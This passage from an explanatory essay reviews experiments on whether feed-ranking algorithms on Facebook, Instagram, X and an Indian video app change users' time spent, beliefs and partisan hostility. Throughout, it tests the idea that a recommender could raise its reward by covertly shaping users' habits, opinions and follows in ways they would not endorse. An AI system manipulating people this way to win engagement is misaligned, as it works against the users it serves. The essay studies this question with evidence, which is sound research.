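Participants also cut their use by 39% for $2.50 an hour, so they can't have valued much of that time highly. This is evidence against a powerful compulsion in the average user, but not necessarily in the heaviest users. The payments slightly improved a broad measure of well-being, mostly because people could concentrate better, but had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about 22 cents per person per day, which would come to roughly $19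 billion a year across American social media users.

Scientific American cites evidence that young people who use social media in moderation have higher overall well-being than those who don't use it at all. Social media may not be the cause, since teenagers with more friends may have more reason to join. But the finding suggests that compulsive use differs from use in general, and that researchers should study the two separately.

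The definition of manipulation used here depends on whether people endorse the influence on them, not on whether heavy use counts as an addiction. The demand for time limits suggests that people don't endorse some of their use. It is less clear whether the influence is covert. Participants predicted quite accurately how long their habits would last, so the habits weren't hidden from them, but they may still have had little idea of how their feeds were strengthening those habits.

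## Whether feed ranking changes what people believe

A recommender might also increase its reward by changing people's opinions, but only if what it shows them can affect those opinions. Researchers have tested this by randomly giving some users a different feed and then asking everyone about politics. None of these experiments varied the horizon, so they are grade 3 evidence at best and test the theory only indirectly. On the imitation YouTube site, 23 minutes of slanted recommendations rarely changed what people thought. Most of the experiments on real platforms lasted much longer.

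### Three changes to Facebook's feed in 2020

Academics and Meta researchers ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Prithvi Iyer, 2023) reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw an invitation to take part and 193,880 (1.3%) agreed. Three of the experiments changed people's feeds for three months, each with about 23,000 Facebook users. One showed the newest posts first, one removed reshared posts, and one demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share the user's politics ("like-minded sources"). The table shows how the mix of posts changed.

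| Feed | From like-minded sources | From sources on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Newest first | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% |

People with the chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, they saw over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources but only about half as much uncivil content. Their political attitudes, knowledge of the election and likelihood of voting didn't measurably change. The increase in untrustworthy content and the decrease in uncivil content could have had opposing effects that canceled out.

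Removing reshares cut the amount of political news people saw and had no detectable effect on polarization. But it reduced how much people knew about the news, according to *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a summary from CITAP, a research center at the University of North Carolina. So the surveys could detect a change in knowledge, even though they found none in what people thought of the parties.

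*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment in the most detail. It reports that on a typical day the average person in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. With the changed feed, it was 92 out of 255. People with the changed feed responded to a larger share of the like-minded posts they saw, which suggests that they still wanted such posts.

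Nyhan and colleagues measured eight outcomes, including hostility toward the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations. The eighth, on voting and views of the candidates, was 0.056 and less precise. The researchers could rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight outcomes. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge, and none of the 272 estimates was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

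For ethical reasons, the experiment only reduced like-minded content. Increasing it might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them. Nyhan and colleagues point out that the design can't measure the effects of participants' earlier years on Facebook, though they found no sign that the effect of the reduction depended on how long someone had used the site.

Nick Clegg gave Meta's reading of the results in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, writing that they added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. This is a fair summary of the experiments if it is limited to effects within three months. Clegg also said the outside researchers had been fully independent. They had the final say over the papers, and Meta couldn't block publication. But Meta employees ran the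 analyses on the raw data, and the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, concluded that "independence by permission is not independent at all".

### The emergency measures

While the study was running around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the paper on the chronological feed didn't report these changes, although they altered the usual Facebook ranking that its control group received.

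An analysis of a separate dataset from Meta found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. The original paper had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. At that rate, if the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the ranked feed would contain about 59. Without a 24% cut, it would have contained about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%.

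This is only a rough correction, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the emergency changes took effect around election day, almost six weeks into the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of misinformation after the election might have hidden part of the effect. Guess and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider that insufficient, because the comparison changed partway through the experiment.

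The objection seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation, but it weakens the finding on attitudes less. If anything, the emergency measures widened the gap between the two groups' exposure to untrustworthy sources, and their attitudes still didn't diverge. However, the measures may also have removed some of the material that makes ranked feeds polarizing, in which case the experiment would have missed an effect that Facebook has at other times.

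### Removing untrustworthy sources

Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues published a further experiment from the same project in July 2026, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*. They cut people's exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% on both platforms over several months. This had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had been seeing a lot of this content.

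The experiment had little to remove for most participants. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, explains in an article republished by UTS that such sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. The experiment removed about three posts out of 250 a day. A recommender that selected posts to change someone's views would presumably show far more than three a day, so this result sets no upper limit on the effect it could have.

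The heaviest users are a better test. For the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups. But if the nearly 16,000 participants resembled Facebook's users in general, only about 400 of them would have belonged to this group. With 200 in each arm, the experiment could detect only shifts of about 0.28 standard deviations or larger among them. Rizoiu notes that the estimates for heavy users were less precise.

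He also points out that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice. For posts about COVID vaccines, he cites an estimate that unflagged misleading material had 46 times the total impact of everything fact-checkers caught. The emergency measures were also active during this experiment, so it tested further cleaning of a feed Meta had already cleaned.

Rizoiu calls the study good science and worries mainly that companies will use it to argue that moderation is pointless. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so nobody could repeat the experiment there today in the same form.

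### A month of random videos

The Meta experiments reordered posts from friends and pages people had chosen, most of which they could have seen anyway. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studies a more drastic change on an Indian platform with about 200 million users, which Kalra gives the pseudonym TipTop and describes as similar to TikTok. TipTop replaced the personalized feed with random posts for 2 million randomly chosen users. Another 6 million kept the usual ranking, which aimed to maximize time spent on the platform.

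Carroll and colleagues proposed using a random recommender as a baseline for how people's tastes would shift "naturally". TipTop came unusually close to running that comparison on real people. Users couldn't opt in, so the results don't depend on who volunteers.

Over a month, people with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts, mostly attacks on India's Muslim minority, and spent 35% less time on the app. Those who had previously seen the most toxic content saw 49% less of it, but those who had seen the least went from about 10 toxic posts a month to 13.

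After the personalized feed stopped supplying toxic posts, people were 18% more likely to share one when they saw it. If the feed had been creating their appetite for these posts, they should have become less interested. Many of the heaviest viewers also used TipTop less and reported spending more time on other apps. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes, and it was large enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points.

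Kalra concludes that people's behavior online mostly reflects tastes they already have. The survey supports this over the period it covers. Her mathematical model estimates that a 1% cut in exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%, but this is weaker support because the model assumes that people's underlying preferences are fixed. Most users in the experiment had also been watching personalized feeds before it began. If TipTop had given them a taste for hateful posts the previous year, a month of random videos might not have removed it.

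### Turning down partisan hostility on X

Two experiments on X changed what people thought or felt. One targeted the posts most likely to make people dislike their political opponents. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that reordered the feed as people opened it. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

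The study involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. After three days with an unchanged feed, some had hostile posts moved far down their feeds for a week, and others had extra hostile posts from their own side added for a week. Each group had its own control group. The day after the experiment, everyone rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

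People who saw less hostility felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-run growth in partisan dislike among Americans, but no one checked whether the effects lasted even a second week. Surveys shown in the feed also found changes in anger and sadness, which had disappeared by the final survey.

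Each estimate is barely statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The results are more convincing together because the two changes moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts. Most participants also said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't adjusting their answers to please the researchers.

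A recommender benefits from making people hostile only if hostile people use the app more. The study found no evidence that they do. Neither change had a significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. But a week may be too short for such an effect to appear, and the study was too small to detect an increase of the size that platforms usually count as a success.

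### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking instead of one the researchers had designed. In 2023 X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the study could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

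| | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility toward the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In one experiment, 25.2% of people who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president. Switching the algorithm off changed neither view, although that part of the experiment had three times as many people.

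This is probably because the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed about a fifth more conservative posts than the chronological feed did and fewer than half as many posts from news outlets. People who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Much of the algorithm's influence remains after people switch it off because they still follow the same accounts.

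This would help explain why the Meta experiments found no effect, since they removed ranking for people who had already had it for years. It also suggests how a recommender could affect users for a long time without first changing their minds. A follow keeps producing clicks for months, and a recommender with a long horizon could get credit for them. A myopic recommender would get no credit for those later clicks, but it might still produce the follow by showing someone an engaging post.

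Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, and the contrast between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off remained. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may still differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as being easier to influence. The experiment also wasn't a clean test of first exposure, because Twitter had introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016 and many of these users had probably tried it before.

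The shift was toward conservative views, mainly among Republicans and independents. X's algorithm showed both parties' supporters more conservative content, but that doesn't mean it had learned to make people conservative. It could have been favoring posts that got a lot of engagement, many of which were conservative in 2023, or the company could have chosen to favor conservative posts. Testing whether the change in opinions benefited X would require checking whether the people whose views moved went on to use X more.

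The lack of change in partisanship agrees with the Meta studies. In a summary from the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues change quickly, whereas political identities might take much longer than a few weeks to change. This could explain some of the disagreement between studies, because several of the main outcomes in the Meta studies were about identity and hostility toward the other party.

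### What people say they want to see

Manipulation, as defined here, also requires that people wouldn't endorse the influence. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they collected posts for 806 Twitter users. For each user, they took the first ten posts that the platform's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. They mixed the posts together and asked them about each one.

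The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other party (0.24). The ranked political posts also left people feeling worse about the other party (0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see posts like these, people rated the ranked ones slightly higher overall (0.06) but the ranked political ones lower (0.18). So the algorithm selected political posts that people engaged with but, when asked, wanted less.

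Milli and colleagues found that ranked posts made people feel more of every emotion they were asked about: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry. They reasoned that platforms run A/B tests to find the ranking that keeps users coming back in the long run, and that people come back to things that make them feel good.

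They then built a third feed from the ten posts each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed based on what people say they want could therefore be more pleasant and more one-sided. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. A platform could presumably find more posts that are both civil and from the other side.

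People answered right after reading each post, so the study can't show that anyone's opinions changed for longer than a few minutes. Disliking a post also isn't the same as rejecting its influence, since someone might find an angry post about a real scandal unpleasant and still be glad to have read it.

### What the null results can rule out

The table gives the smallest effect that each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting, where the published figures allow an estimate. The estimates for the chronological feed, reshares and untrustworthy sources are based only on the number of participants, while those for the experiments on X and Twitter are based on the reported uncertainty.

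| Experiment | Time with the changed feed | Detectable effect (standard deviations unless stated) | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed; no reshares | 3 months | About 0.04 | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 3 months | 0.019 for hostility among participants | None detected |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | 3 months | About 0.04 | None detected |
| Kalra | About a month | Ruled out 5 percentage points | None detected |
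| Piccardi and colleagues | 1 week | About 3 degrees out of 100 | 2.1 and 2.5 degrees |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | 7 weeks | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | 7 weeks | 0.06 | None detected |
| Milli and colleagues | One survey | About 0.07 | 0.17 |

The Meta figures apply to the people who took part. Estimates for all Facebook users are less precise because the researchers had to give extra weight to participants who resembled non-volunteers. Nyhan and colleagues could therefore detect a shift of 0.019 among participants, but could rule out only shifts of 0.12 or more for users in general.

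The experiments on X that found changes in lasting opinions or feelings were smaller than the experiments that found none. Small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because a true effect near the limit of what they can detect reaches statistical significance mainly when chance pushes the estimate upward. The real effects on X could therefore be somewhat smaller than those in the table. But the Meta experiments don't refute the X findings, because they changed different things on a different platform, and all of them removed something.

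An experiment that removes part of a feed will be slow to show the feed's effect on opinions if that effect fades slowly. Suppose years of ranked feeds had moved people's opinions by 0.2 standard deviations, and half of that shift would fade within two years of switching to another feed. After three months, opinions would have moved back by only about 8% of the shift, or 0.017 standard deviations. The experiment on like-minded sources had about a 70% chance of detecting a change that small in participants' hostility toward the other party. The other Meta experiments would probably have missed it. A study that didn't adjust for people's earlier answers would need more than 50,000 people in each group to detect it reliably.

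Slow influence is not necessarily strong. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large panels of Americans and found no significant link between their use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram and a decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study did not randomize social media use, so other differences between participants could have hidden an effect.

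Longer experiments would still miss population-wide effects. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people learn from ranking what to post, which changes what everyone can see. The European parties that told Facebook they had become more negative are a possible example. Suppose harsher posts from politicians raised every user's hostility by 0.05 standard deviations, whichever feed they had, and the ranking of a user's own feed added another 0.01. An experiment comparing two feeds would find only the 0.01, because the 0.05 is the same in both groups and cancels out.

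Friends also made the two groups more alike, because people with the chronological feed still saw posts by friends with ranked feeds. Changing the feed for a whole region, including the politicians and publishers who write mainly for that region, would capture both kinds of effect. Nyhan and colleagues suggest experiments on new users, which would address the slow effects instead. New users have no feed history and follow hardly anyone, so researchers could watch the feed's influence build up from the start.
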